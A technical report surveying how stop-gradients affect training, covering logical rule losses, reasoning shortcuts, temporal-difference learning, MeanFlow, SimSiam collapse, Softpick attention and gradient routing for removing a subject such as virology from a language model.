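The high figures for the condition are not very impressive, because a program could reach them without looking at the images. Two digits drawn at random are both zeros about 1% of the time and match about 10% of the time. For the pair rule, always lowering the condition would therefore be right about 99% of the time, and always raising the consequent would be right about 10% of the time. The Łukasiewicz figures of 93% and 7% are no better than such blind guessing.

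They do show which correction was right. The Łukasiewicz formula pushes the condition and the consequent equally hard on every pair, and these rules have no real exceptions. Since 7% of the push on consequents fell on true ones and 93% of the push on conditions fell on false ones, nearly all of the push must have fallen on pairs where both statements were true (7%) or both were false (93%). When both were false, the right correction was modus tollens, which blocking learning through the condition would have prevented.

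### Learning what a digit is not

The pair rule mentions individual digits only in its condition, so it can never directly teach the network that an image is a zero, only that it is not a zero. When van Krieken and colleagues trained with the pair rules alone, 95% of the gradient went to the conditions.

These negative corrections turned out to be valuable. The network reached 97.3% with all three kinds of rule and 95.9% without the pair rules, a larger drop than from leaving out either of the other kinds. (These runs used a different optimizer and a different formula for "if", so their accuracies are comparable with one another but not with those in the table above.)

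If a designer blocked the conditions of the pair rules, the rules would directly train only the part of the network that judges whether two images match. The part that identifies digits might still improve indirectly, because both parts use the same lower layers. Training with only the symmetry rule, which doesn't involve any particular digit, gave 95.8%.

### The Gödel formula is not a stop-gradient

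Van Krieken and colleagues infer from the Gödel result that the condition's gradient is necessary, since the two formulas otherwise have the same slopes. Those other slopes do match in the formulas, but not in this experiment's loss, which uses the logarithm of each rule's truth value. Taking the logarithm divides every slope by the truth value, and the two formulas give different truth values for the same predictions.

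The table shows the upward push on the consequent for two pairs, one whose condition is probably true and one whose statements are both probably false.

| Formula | Push on Y at X = 0.9, Y = 0.2 | Push on Y at X = 0.1, Y = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 5 | 100 |
| Łukasiewicz | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Product rule | 3.2 | 0.11 |

With the Gödel formula, the gradient on the consequent is 20 times larger when both statements are probably false than when the condition is probably true. With the product rule, it is about 29 times smaller in the first case than in the second, because it is scaled by the condition's truth value. A stop-gradient on the condition X would leave this scaling in place. Argmax would remove the gradient entirely whenever the condition isn't the top choice.

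The Gödel result is thus good evidence against raising consequents whose conditions are probably false, but weak evidence against a stop-gradient. A fairer test would have compared the Łukasiewicz formula with and without a stop-gradient on X, so that only the condition's slope changed. The experiments don't include that comparison, nor do they test the product rule with a stop-gradient.

In the measurements for the product rule, 91% of the push went to the condition, and nearly all of that was in the right direction. A stop-gradient would have removed it and left only the 9% that went to the consequent, of which 73% was right. The network would probably have learned less from the rules, but they wouldn't necessarily have made it worse than training on labels alone. The 73% might not hold up, because it comes from a network whose conditions were also learning. With the conditions blocked,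 the network would be more likely to keep mistaking an image for a zero, and the rules would keep pushing up consequents based on that mistake.

### When lowering the condition does harm

He and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and regard implication bias, the downward push on conditions, as a fault in the loss. By their definition, a formula has this bias if lowering a condition that is already close to 0 can still make the rule truer. The product rule has it because its slope with respect to the condition doesn't shrink as the condition approaches 0.

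The Gödel formula in the digit experiment has no implication bias, since its slope with respect to the condition is always zero, yet it gave the worst accuracy there. Removing the bias is evidently not enough if the formula then raises the wrong consequents. He et al. did not test this formula. The formula they call "Gödel" is the larger of 1 − X and Y, which does lower conditions.

In the colored-shapes experiment by He and colleagues, described earlier, the network stopped calling anything blue after training with either of two rules. With one of the rules, it also began to get shapes wrong, even though it was trained with shape labels. The researchers explain that the rule's loss outweighed the label loss.

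The paper's explanation doesn't fully account for why "blue" disappeared. In the rule "if circle then blue", "blue" is the consequent, and the formula can only push a consequent up. "Blue" probably disappeared because the network predicts shape and color from one shared hidden layer, so lowering "circle" could also lower "blue".

### Giving less weight to small losses

He and colleagues propose a remedy that blocks nothing. Their Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss, or RILL, reduces the influence of examples on which the rule's loss is already small. Most of these examples either satisfy the rule properly or have nothing to do with it. RILL comes in three versions:

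- ignore every loss below a threshold
- square every loss
- square the losses below a threshold and leave the others alone

Squaring works because the slope of a squared loss is twice the loss times the original slope, so a small loss produces a small slope. Applied to the loss X(1 − Y), it has these effects:

| Prediction | Loss | Slopes for X and Y | Slopes after squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1, Y = 0 | 1 | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
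| X = 0.9, Y = 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.8, −0.9 | 1.15, −1.30 |
| X = 0.1, Y = 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.95, −0.1 | 0.18, −0.02 |

After squaring, an irrelevant example lowers its condition about 11 times less strongly than an outright failure does.

Squaring doesn't change the ratio between the two slopes in any single example. In the middle row, it is 8 to 9 both before and after. If these are the dialogue tracker's predictions, training still lowers the correct earlier prediction of 0.9 nearly as strongly as it raises the later one. RILL therefore helps when thousands of irrelevant examples gradually weaken a condition, but it doesn't protect a condition that is correct in the current example.

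Van Krieken and colleagues arrived at a similar remedy, passing the product rule's truth through an S-shaped curve that multiplies its slopes by about 0.1 when the truth is near 1 and by about 2.3 when it is 0.5. They found that the curve made no difference with one optimizer (96.3% accuracy with and without it) but raised accuracy from 96.9% to 97.3% with another. The two groups disagree about whether lowering conditions is useful, but both designed losses that put less of the gradient on conditions that are already low.

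RILL had a much larger effect in a task built from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. He and colleagues let each kind of object stand for a digit and arranged the photographs in sums, so four photographs might represent 1 + 5 = 06. They wrote 100 rules, such as "if the first photograph is a 5 and the second is a 2, then the third is a 0 and the fourth is a 7". The network had one to eight labeled photographs of each kind and many unlabeled sums.

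| Loss for the rules | Accuracy, 8 labels per class | Accuracy, 1 label per class |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fuzzy loss | 0.189 | 0.190 |
| Semantic Loss | 0.727 | 0.679 |
| RILL, squared | 0.850 | 0.858 |
| RILL, threshold | 0.855 | 0.858 |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so the network with the plain loss learned very little, and it did no better with eight labels per class than with one. With RILL, the network reached 86% accuracy using the same rules and ten labeled photographs.

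The gains nearly vanished in a second task, which used 100 kinds of object in 20 broader groups and rules such as "if it is a shark, then it is a fish". With one label per class, accuracy on the 100 kinds was 0.230 without rules, 0.229 with the plain loss and at most 0.236 with RILL, and results varied by 0.004 to 0.010 between runs. He and colleagues point out that these rules contain much less information, since knowing that something is a fish doesn't tell you which kind of fish it is. Implication bias also did little harm in this task, as accuracy with the plain loss was about the same as without rules.

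They also tried making each rule work in both directions, so that evidence for the consequent would raise the condition again. This didn't help once they removed some of the rules, because the two-way versions were then false. If 1 + 4 is the only remaining rule for a total of 05, its two-way version implies that every 05 comes from a 1 and a 4, which is wrong for 2 + 3.

### Why the two results differ

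The two groups used different images, networks and losses, so their results cannot prove any single cause. Three differences between the tasks probably matter.

The number of labels matters. In the digit experiment, 1% of the images is roughly 60 per digit, enough for 95% accuracy without any rules. When such a network gives a condition a value near 0, the condition is nearly always false. If the rules push the network's output for "zero" too low, training on the labeled zeros raises it again. With one to eight labels per class, the network is often wrong about which conditions are false, and the labels do little to counteract the rules. He et al. say that implication bias may do no harm when labels are plentiful, the rules are complete and the training method is robust.

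The completeness of the rules matters because the network's probabilities have a fixed total. In the sums, each photograph's ten probabilities add up to 1, so the truth values of the 100 possible conditions, one for each pair of digits, also add up to 1. Training therefore can't lower all of them at once. If only 40 rules remain, training can move probability to the 60 pairs that no rule mentions, which satisfies all 40 rules without the network learning anything. He and colleagues found that accuracy tended to fall as they removed rules, and that it fell less with RILL. The colored shapes are an extreme case, with only one rule and three other colors for the probability to move to.

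The third difference is which side of the rule tends to be wrong, which depends on the examples the designer applies it to. Li and colleagues' missing-six task differs from the pairs of digits in this respect. Its rule says that an image that looks like a 9 upside down must be a 6. Takemura and Inoue applied the rule only to images of sixes, so its condition should always be true. A network trained without the rule recognized a 9 in 67% of the rotated test images and never recognized a 6. The consequent was always wrong and the condition was usually right, so modus ponens was the correction to make. A stop-gradient would have kept the rule from lowering the condition instead, but the experiments don't include one.

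The carry-over rule in the dialogue tracker can resemble either task. After a correct prediction of "expensive", the rule's condition is true and blocking removes only bad corrections, but after a false one, blocking removes the good correction and trains the tracker to repeat its mistake. A designer can estimate how common each case is by labeling a few hundred examples on which the rule fails and counting how often the condition is wrong and how often the conclusion is.

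### Examples that break the rule

A designer can also penalize the network for denying a condition by training on examples that break the rule. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2025) studies the rule that at most one of two traffic lights is on, which is equivalent to "if red is on, then green is off". The network takes two handwritten digits as input, with 1 for a light that is on and 0 for one that is off, and the label indicates only whether the pair obeys the rule.

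If every training pair obeys the rule, a network can satisfy it by never reporting a red light. On a pair with both lights on, the right answer is that the rule fails, and the loss is −log(red × green). This loss is about 4.7 when the network gives red 0.01 and green 0.9, and falls to about 0.2 when it gives both 0.9. Training on such pairs therefore raises the network's output for red again.

Earlier researchers reported that networks trained on this problem arbitrarily settle on one of the permitted combinations. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires did not see this when they trained on both pairs that obey the rule and pairs that break it. They attribute the earlier finding to a loss that used only pairs that obey the rule.

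This works for the traffic lights because a pair with both lights on is easy to produce. Non-black ravens are rare, so there are few such examples for a rule about ravens. For the carry-over rule, a designer would need conversations in which a price preference lapses even though the user has mentioned no other price.

### Rules that hold with the wrong meaning

A network can also satisfy a rule without denying its condition, by giving the predicates the wrong meanings, which is called a reasoning shortcut. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. Training rewards only the correct decision to stop or go, so the network may learn a "red light" predicate that also responds to pedestrians. Every decision in training is still correct, so accuracy can't reveal the problem.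 It appears when the rules change, for example if the car is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency as long as nobody is in the road.

Takemura and Inoue studied a small version of this in which it is possible to list every shortcut. The network sees pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 4, labeled only with their sum, and only four combinations occur:

0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 4 = 6

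The sums determine how the network must read 0 and 1, but not 2, 3 and 4. Three readings fit:

| Reading of a 2 | Reading of a 3 | Reading of a 4 | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 4 = 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 + 2 = 5, 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 + 1 = 5, 4 + 2 = 6 |

Adding the combination 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct reading. Takemura and Inoue tested several systems with and without such additions. NeurASP uses a logic solver to compute gradients, and MatLP is their own method.

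| Combinations in training | NeurASP (%) | MatLP (%) | Semantic Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original four | 41.1 | 41.1 | 19.1 |
| Plus 0 + 2 = 2 | 97.4 | 68.3 | 19.1 |
| Plus 0 + 2 = 2, 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 27.1 |

A network that learned either wrong reading would read every 0 and 1 correctly and every 2, 3 and 4 wrongly, and should score 41.1%. NeurASP and MatLP therefore probably learned a shortcut, and the extra combinations removed it. MatLP reached only 68.3% when a single reading was left, so training may not find the solution even when it is unique.

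Shortcuts can't fully explain the lower scores, though Takemura and Inoue also describe these as shortcuts. Any network that gets all four sums right must read 0 and 1 correctly and so score at least 41%. The network trained with Semantic Loss scored 19.1%, so it wasn't getting all four sums right.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, which are ways to swap concepts while keeping every rule true. Marconato and colleagues name three other influences: the coverage of the training data, the functions the network can learn, and the loss. The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. They consider it an open problem to find an effective remedy that requires little labeling.

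Stopping the gradient at a condition doesn't remove a symmetry. In the digit sums, the label is already fixed, and the shortcut arises entirely among the predictions that learn. If a predicate has no labels and appears only in conditions, stopping the gradient can leave it with no meaning.

A fixed predicate helps if its meaning is already right. Suppose a designer keeps a reliable detector for the digit 2 fixed. The network must then read a 3 correctly to get 2 + 3 = 5, and a 4 correctly to get 2 + 4 = 6. This removes the ambiguity, just as the extra combination 0 + 2 = 2 does. If the fixed detector instead reads every 2 as a 3, the network can still get all four sums right by reading a 3 as a 2 and a 4 as a 3. The loss falls to zero, and training gives no sign that the network is misreading three of the five digits.

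## Does training still settle on a good solution when gradients are stopped?

With small enough steps, ordinary gradient descent on a smooth loss lowers the loss at every update, so training can't return to a point it has already left. A stop-gradient removes that guarantee. Training then follows a semi-gradient, which omits some of the derivatives and may not point downhill on any loss.

### Four rules that chase each other

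In this example, training can directly adjust the truth values a and b of two statements, A and B. The table lists four rules about these statements, each rule's loss, and the slopes that remain when a stop-gradient blocks every condition.

| Rule | Loss | Slope for a | Slope for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A then B | a(1 − b) | 0 | −a |
| If B then not A | ba | b | 0 |
| If not A then not B | (1 − a)b | 0 | 1 − a |
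| If not B then A | (1 − b)(1 − a) | −(1 − b) | 0 |

These rules contradict one another, since A leads to B, B to not A, not A to not B, and not B back to A. The first two losses add up to a and the last two to 1 − a, so the total is 1 for any truth values. If no gradients are stopped, they all cancel and the truth values don't change, which is sensible because no assignment can satisfy the rules.

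With the conditions blocked, the slopes in the table add up to 2b − 1 for a and 1 − 2a for b. Training moves the opposite way:

rate of change of a = 1 − 2b

rate of change of b = 2a − 1

If a starts at 0.7 and b at 0.5, at first only b changes, and it rises. Once b is above 0.5, a starts to fall, and once a is below 0.5, b falls too. With infinitely small steps, the pair would circle (0.5, 0.5) forever at a distance of 0.2, but finite steps make it spiral outward. At a step size of 0.1, each update increases the distance from the center by about 2%, and a drops below 0 at the 48th step. The total loss stays at 1 throughout, so training would appear to have finished on a plot of it.

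No loss has this update as its gradient, because a path that always goes downhill can't return to its starting height. We can also check this without following the path. For any smooth loss, raising b must have the same effect on a's rate of change as raising a has on b's. Here the two effects are −2 and 2.

Training can still settle even when it fails the test. The rule "if A then B" on its own, with its condition blocked, also fails, because raising a makes b rise faster while raising b has no effect on a. But training raises b to 1 and stops. The cycle needs feedback, which the four rules create because each statement is a condition in some rules and a consequent in others.

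Adding a label can stop the cycling, but training can still settle on the wrong answer. Suppose A is labeled true in the training data, which adds (1 − a)² to the loss. If gradients flow through the rules' conditions, a rises to 1, but if those gradients are blocked, training spirals in to a = 0.5 and b = 1, where the label pushes a up as hard as the rule "if B then not A" pushes it down.

### Argmax conditions cycle too

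Training can also fail to settle when the conditions are computed with argmax, even though it then follows the true slope of the loss that the network computes. Suppose each condition is 1 if its statement is the more likely of the two options and 0 otherwise. Then a falls at a steady rate when b is above 0.5 and rises when b is below 0.5, while b rises when a is above 0.5 and falls when a is below 0.5. From the same starting point, a and b trace a diamond instead of a circle.

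| Path of (a, b) | Loss at the start | Loss at the end |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.7) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| (0.5, 0.7) to (0.3, 0.5) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| (0.3, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.3) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| (0.5, 0.3) to (0.7, 0.5) | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Training lowers the loss by 0.4 along every side of the diamond. At each corner, a condition flips, a different rule takes effect, and the loss jumps back to 1.2, so a plot of the loss shows a sawtooth. Gradient descent doesn't account for the jumps because they have no slope.

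A large rule set can contain a loop of four contradictory rules by accident, though few designers would write one on purpose. Some other training methods work only because they use a stop-gradient.

### Learning from one's own later prediction

Reinforcement learning trains a program through rewards. Many of its methods learn a value function, V, which predicts the total reward still to come from a given state. Temporal-difference learning trains this prediction against the one the program makes a step later:

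loss = (V(current state) − SG(reward + γ × V(next state)))²

The discount γ, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The later prediction draws on more information, so it serves as a label for the earlier one. (In the carry-over rule it was the other way round.)

Suppose a game starts in state S and ends after one move, which leads with equal probability to W, with a reward of 1, or L, with a reward of 0. The game is short enough to use a discount of 1. The correct values are 0.5 for S, 1 for W and 0 for L.

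| Training | V(S) | V(W) | V(L) | Average loss per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With stop-gradient | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Without | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Without the stop-gradient, training can reduce the prediction error caused by the coin flip by moving the values of W and L closer together. It settles on a value of 0.75 for W, although W always gives a reward of 1. The wrong values have half the loss of the correct ones, so a designer who compared losses would pick the wrong version.

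### The stopgrad regression principle

Shen and colleagues found a template that covers temporal-difference learning and several newer methods. The loss has to have the form

loss = ½ × average of (f(x) − SG(T))²

where f is the model, x is an input, and T is a target that may depend on the model and on a label. The model appears exactly once outside the stop-gradient. Inside it, the model can appear in any way, but the label may only be multiplied by something and added.

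Under these conditions, training is at rest exactly when, for every input the data cover,

f(x) = T, with the label replaced by its average for that x

The derivation is short. Since f(x) occurs once outside the stop-gradient, the slope with respect to it is f(x) − T. Averaging over labels leaves f(x) unchanged, and because T is linear in the label, averaging T is the same as putting the average label into it. Training rests where the result is 0. (The theorem also requires the data to cover the input space without gaps and the target to vary continuously.)

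For temporal-difference learning, the label consists of the reward and the next state. The resting condition is the Bellman equation, which sets each state's value to the average reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. This equation is known to have only one solution when the discount factor γ is below 1. Q-learning, which learns values for actions and uses the best available next action in its target, fits the same template.

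Shen and colleagues also give a condition under which the loss identifies the right answer. If the factor that multiplies the label doesn't depend on the model, label noise adds the same constant to every model's loss. If only one model's loss gets down to that constant, that model is the only resting point. The coin-flip game doesn't meet this condition because the noise enters through the model's own values for W and L, so a wrong answer could have the lower loss.

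A resting point doesn't help if training moves away from it, which can happen when gradients are stopped. Suppose the model is a single number f, trained with squared error toward the target 2f − 1, and the gradient through the target is stopped. The only resting point is f = 1. At f = 1.1 the target is 1.2, so training raises f, which raises the target further. Without the stop-gradient, the loss is ½(1 − f)², and training moves f to 1.

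Rule losses of the kind in this report are not squared distances, which changes where they settle. Suppose the tracker's previous prediction was 0.45 for "expensive", 0.40 for "moderate" and 0.15 for "cheap", and the carry-over rules for all three prices apply with their conditions blocked. Their total loss is

1 − (0.45 × new "expensive" + 0.40 × new "moderate" + 0.15 × new "cheap")

The new probabilities must add up to 1, so the loss is smallest when "expensive" has a probability of 1. If the tracker trains long enough on this example alone, it ends up with the same result argmax would have given. If the loss were instead the squared distance to the blocked probabilities, the tracker would settle at 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15.

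### MeanFlow and the noisy velocity

Some image generators begin with random noise and turn it into a picture by following a velocity field, which gives the direction to move at every moment. This usually takes many small steps. A flow map covers the distance from time t to a later time u in one jump, and MeanFlow is a method for learning one. Its network f predicts the average velocity over the jump, which obeys an exact identity:

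average velocity = current velocity + (u − t) × (rate at which the average velocity changes along the path)

The true current velocity is unknown, so MeanFlow replaces it with the velocity of one random path between a noise sample and a training image, which is correct only on average. This noisy velocity appears both on its own and inside the rate of change, where it multiplies the network's slope. MeanFlow puts a stop-gradient on the rate of change.

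Shen and colleagues prove that the true flow map is then the only resting point. Without the stop-gradient, the true flow map is no longer a resting point, for much the same reason as in the coin-flip game. The network can make its target less noisy by becoming less sensitive to its input. In their one-dimensional example, this would push the map to send different starting points to more similar ends. They stress that the noisy substitute causes the problem, since full gradients would be sound if the loss contained the true velocity.

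They also ask whether training gets to the resting point. MeanFlow's semi-gradient fails the symmetry test, as do those of three related methods, so the usual theory of gradient descent doesn't apply. But they find an explicit formula for the map at every moment of training. For MeanFlow, it is the true flow map from t up to a hand-off time s, followed by the network's untrained map from s to u, where

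s = u − (u − t) × e^(−training time)

For a jump from 0 to 1, s is about 0.63 after one unit of training time and 0.95 after three. The untrained part shrinks toward zero, and under mild extra conditions the error shrinks exponentially.

The proof assumes that the model has unlimited capacity, so its output at each input can change independently, and that training takes infinitely small steps computed from all the data. Real networks share parameters between inputs and learn from noisy batches. For the three related methods, the proof also assumes that earlier training has made the network's instantaneous velocity perfect. A simulation by Shen and colleagues adjusted the map point by point on a grid, so its almost perfect match to the formula supports the algebra but doesn't test these assumptions.

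Their image experiments trained real networks to generate small images, using two other flow-map losses, Eulerian and Lagrangian self-distillation, and varied only what was behind a stop-gradient. The "slim" versions stop gradients through everything the template requires. FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

| Loss | Blocked terms | FID, 1 step | FID, 10 steps | FID, 100 steps | Memory (GiB) |
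|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eulerian | None | 34.3 | 11.8 | 4.9 | 64.6 |
| Eulerian | Original choice | 122.0 | 18.7 | 5.8 | 50.0 |
| Eulerian | Slim | 25.4 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 31.2 |
| Lagrangian | None | 291.9 | 10.7 | 3.2 | 60.8 |
| Lagrangian | Original choice | 25.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 41.0 |
| Lagrangian | Slim | 47.6 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 26.9 |

Neither of the original stop-gradient choices fits the template. The Eulerian one gave worse average scores than no stop-gradient, while the Lagrangian one was the best of its group at a single step. If a choice fits the template, its resting points are known. Fitting the template also roughly halved memory use here, but it doesn't reliably predict image quality.

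### SimSiam, where stopping prevents collapse

Self-supervised learning trains a network on images without labels. A common method makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping and recoloring it, and trains the network to produce similar outputs for both. The network could do this by giving the same output for every image, which researchers call collapse.

*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) introduced SimSiam, a simple method of this type. Both versions go through the same encoder. A small extra network, the predictor, learns to turn the output for one version into the output for the other, and a stop-gradient holds that second output fixed. The versions then swap roles, and the loss averages the two comparisons. To test what the encoder had learned, Chen and He froze it and trained a linear classifier on its outputs for ImageNet, which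 has a thousand classes.

| SimSiam version | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 67.7 |
| No stop-gradient | 0.1 |
| No predictor | 0.1 |
| Predictor kept at its random starting values | 1.5 |

Without the stop-gradient, the loss quickly reached its lowest possible value, −1, and the outputs stopped varying between images. Accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing.

The result without a predictor shows how a stop-gradient can have no effect. Call the two outputs z and w. The loss compares z with a held w, then w with a held z. Together, the two comparisons supply every slope that the stop-gradients removed, and the total is exactly half the ordinary gradient. Training collapses as if nothing had been blocked. With a predictor on one side of each comparison, the halves no longer match. (The version with a fixed random predictor failed differently, as its loss stayed high and it never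 converged.)

*A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) writes out the gradient terms that a stop-gradient blocks in a simplified model with a linear projection. Training improves an output's prediction of its partner. Without a stop-gradient, training also moves the output towards its partner's prediction of it.

In *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) also use the symmetry test to prove that SimSiam's update is in general not the gradient of any smooth function. They prove that linear networks trained with a small penalty on large parameters always collapse without a stop-gradient. With a stop-gradient, the useful resting points are generally stable, so training that starts close to one of them stays there.

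Training that starts elsewhere may still collapse. In 10,000 simulations of a very small linear network, training with a stop-gradient always settled, but it settled at zero 18% of the time. A common variant, which takes its targets from a slowly moving average of past parameters, settled at zero about 7% of the time.

In a realistic test, Ponce and colleagues trained video models for 300,000 steps, using either a plain stop-gradient or a moving average. The parameters never settled under either method. The original loss reached its lowest value early and didn't stay there. Action-recognition accuracy rose at first, then declined late in training with the plain stop-gradient but leveled off with the moving average. A designer therefore can't use the loss to decide when to stop and needs a separate test of what the network has learned.

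Training can also lower a loss by making a helper estimate less accurate. *StruMPL* (2026) describes a model trained on data with many missing labels. The model estimates the chance that each example has a label and uses these estimates to correct for the gaps. Two stop-gradients protect the estimates it relies on. When the one on the estimated chance was removed, training lowered the loss by raising the average estimate from 0.62 to 0.99, which in effect switched off the correction. Error on the main test rose from 41.9 to 44.2. Removing the other stop-gradient raised it to 44.6.

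### Self-supervised learning without a stop-gradient

A penalty on the outputs can also prevent collapse, without stop-gradients. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) uses one called SIGReg. At each step, it projects a batch of outputs onto random directions and measures how far the values along each direction are from a standard bell curve. Identical outputs have no spread in any direction, so the penalty is large. Gradients can then flow through both sides of the comparison. A large vision model trained this way reached 79% on ImageNet in the same kind of test with a frozen encoder.

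*LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026) did the same for video and compared its model with V-JEPA 2, which uses a stop-gradient, a predictor and a moving-average copy. With the same data and total computation, the frozen encoders scored as follows.

| Test | LeVJEPA (%) | V-JEPA 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in still images (ImageNet) | 61.0 | 51.6 |
| Actions (Kinetics-400) | 44.6 | 40.7 |
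| Types of motion (Something-Something-v2) | 40.4 | 42.5 |

This shows that a competitive method can work without a stop-gradient, but not that removing one helps, because the two methods differ in many other ways. For example, LeVJEPA discards 95% of each video's patches during training, so each pass takes so little compute that it could go through the data many more times.

*Laya* (2026), a model of brain recordings, provides a more direct comparison. It uses SIGReg to prevent collapse but also keeps a stop-gradient on the targets, and its designers removed only the stop-gradient.

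| Model | Clinical tasks, with | Clinical tasks, without | Brain-computer interface tasks, with | Brain-computer interface tasks, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 10,000 steps | 0.603 | 0.559 | 0.395 | 0.391 |
| Larger, 20,000 steps | 0.597 | 0.466 | 0.394 | 0.353 |

The stop-gradient helped in every comparison even though it wasn't needed to prevent collapse. *Laya* attributes the larger gap in the second row to longer training, but the model was also a different size, so either could be the cause.

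*AC-JEPA* (2026), which translates images into SMILES, a text notation for molecules, also combines the two. Its stop-gradient keeps the prediction loss from changing the target, because a target that is easy to predict may be useless for writing down the exact molecule. The target still changes because the other losses train the shared network.

### The same forward pass with one blocked term

In most of these comparisons, the stop-gradient affects how training can change the model's own target. A 2026 experiment on language models has no such target and tests what happens when training ignores part of a correct gradient.

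It concerns attention, the step in which a language model decides how much weight each earlier token gets. The usual formula, softmax, gives every token some weight. Softpick, an alternative, gives exactly zero to tokens with negative scores:

weight = positive part of the token's score / (D⁺ + D⁻)

D⁺ sums the contributions of tokens with positive scores, and D⁻ sums those of tokens with negative scores. If one token contributes 2 to D⁺ and another contributes 0.5 to D⁻, their weights are 2/2.5 = 0.8 and 0.

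Sood, Singh and Bansal (2026), in *Underscoring the Problem*, trained ordinary Softpick models and models with a stop-gradient on D⁻. The stop-gradient leaves the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass, tokens with negative scores get no gradient from the Softpick step, so their scores can change only through parameters they share with other tokens. In one test, the models had to repeat a number of up to five digits hidden in filler text.

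| Measure | Softpick, 130M parameters | Stopped, 130M | Softpick, 230M | Stopped, 230M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.965 | 2.973 | 2.909 | 2.857 |
| Number repeated, about 1,024 tokens (%) | 99.8 | 85.6 | 0 | 100 |
| Number repeated, about 2,048 tokens (%) | 65.8 | 55.2 | 0 | 77.6 |
| Dead attention heads | 2 | 0 | 29 of 238 | 23 of 238 |
| Outliers in hidden values (kurtosis) | 229 | 346 | 700 | 695 |
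| Loss added by 4-bit rounding | 2.42 | 4.62 | 6.29 | 6.13 |

A head counts as dead if its output is close to zero for more than 95% of tokens. Outliers make a model harder to store at low precision.

At 130 million parameters, the stopped version was worse on most measures. The paper says it was worse on all of them, but the results show it had fewer dead heads. At 230 million, the stopped version had lower loss and was far better at repeating the number, though the largest outliers in its attention weights were about four times as extreme by the same measure.

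Sood and colleagues trained each version only once at each size, so these differences could be due to chance. Ordinary Softpick's drop from 99.8% to 0 is especially hard to interpret. A second set of test prompts gave nearly the same result, which rules out an unlucky choice of prompts but not an unlucky training run. Sood and colleagues also don't explain why an update that ignores part of the gradient reaches a comparable loss.

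Removing D⁻ from the forward pass was much more damaging. A model trained from scratch this way, with D⁻ still in its gradient, stayed at a loss of 10.39, about the level of random guessing, while its gradients grew beyond a trillion. Removing D⁻ from an already trained Softpick model with 340 million parameters cut its success rate at repeating the number from 96.7% to 0% at the shortest length.

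## Can chosen training data be made to update only chosen parameters?

A stop-gradient in a rule or an attention formula applies to every training example alike, but sometimes the block should depend on the example. For example, a developer might want a language model to learn virology only in a small group of parameters that the developer can delete before releasing the model to the public. Text about viruses should then update only that group, while other text trains the rest.

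Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, gave a general method for making chosen training data update only chosen parameters. For each training example, every link in the computation graph has a weight, and back-propagation multiplies the gradient by that weight when it crosses the link. The forward pass doesn't change. If all the weights are 1, this is ordinary back-propagation. A weight of 0 stops the gradient at that link for that example only.

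In practice, Cloud and colleagues put masks on the outputs of only a few layers. The code for one layer is a stop-gradient with an adjustable strength:

```
act = layer(x)
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

Suppose a unit in the layer outputs 5. With a mask of 0.3, the output is still 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 5 = 5, but only the first term carries a gradient, so the gradient passed back through the unit is multiplied by 0.3. A mask of 0 blocks the gradient. Each example in a batch has its own mask, so a sentence about viruses can train two units of a layer while a recipe in the same batch trains all of them.

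An early test used a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuilds the pictures from them. Cloud and colleagues let the digits 0 to 4 train only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only the last 16, with a penalty on large values. They then trained a separate decoder to rebuild all the digits from the last 16 numbers. It could rebuild 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time. The split doesn't happen by itself, because when a network learns from only one set of digits, its 32 numbers also work well for the other set.

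### Deleting what the designated parameters learned

Cloud and colleagues remove a subject from a language model by adding extra units to some layers, routing chosen words or documents to those units during training, and then deleting the units. They tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They labeled only some of these forest stories and treated the rest as ordinary.

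When every forest story had a label, data filtering, which means training without any of those stories, produced the model that best resisted relearning. When labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained each model on 64 forest stories. Routing also raised the loss on the other stories, and the increase grew with the amount of text they routed.

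In a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 words and word pieces related to virology. Deletion at first raised the loss on both virology text (by 1.69) and ordinary web text (by 1.94). They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and then retrained it on two virology documents. The loss ended 0.18 above its original level for virology and 0.03 above for web text. The gap was almost as large when they left the 20 routed words out of the measurement, so the effect extended beyond those words.

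### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. It works as follows.

1. Split the parameters. In every layer, a few attention heads and feed-forward units are the designated parameters for the target subject. All the others, normally including the word embeddings, are general parameters.
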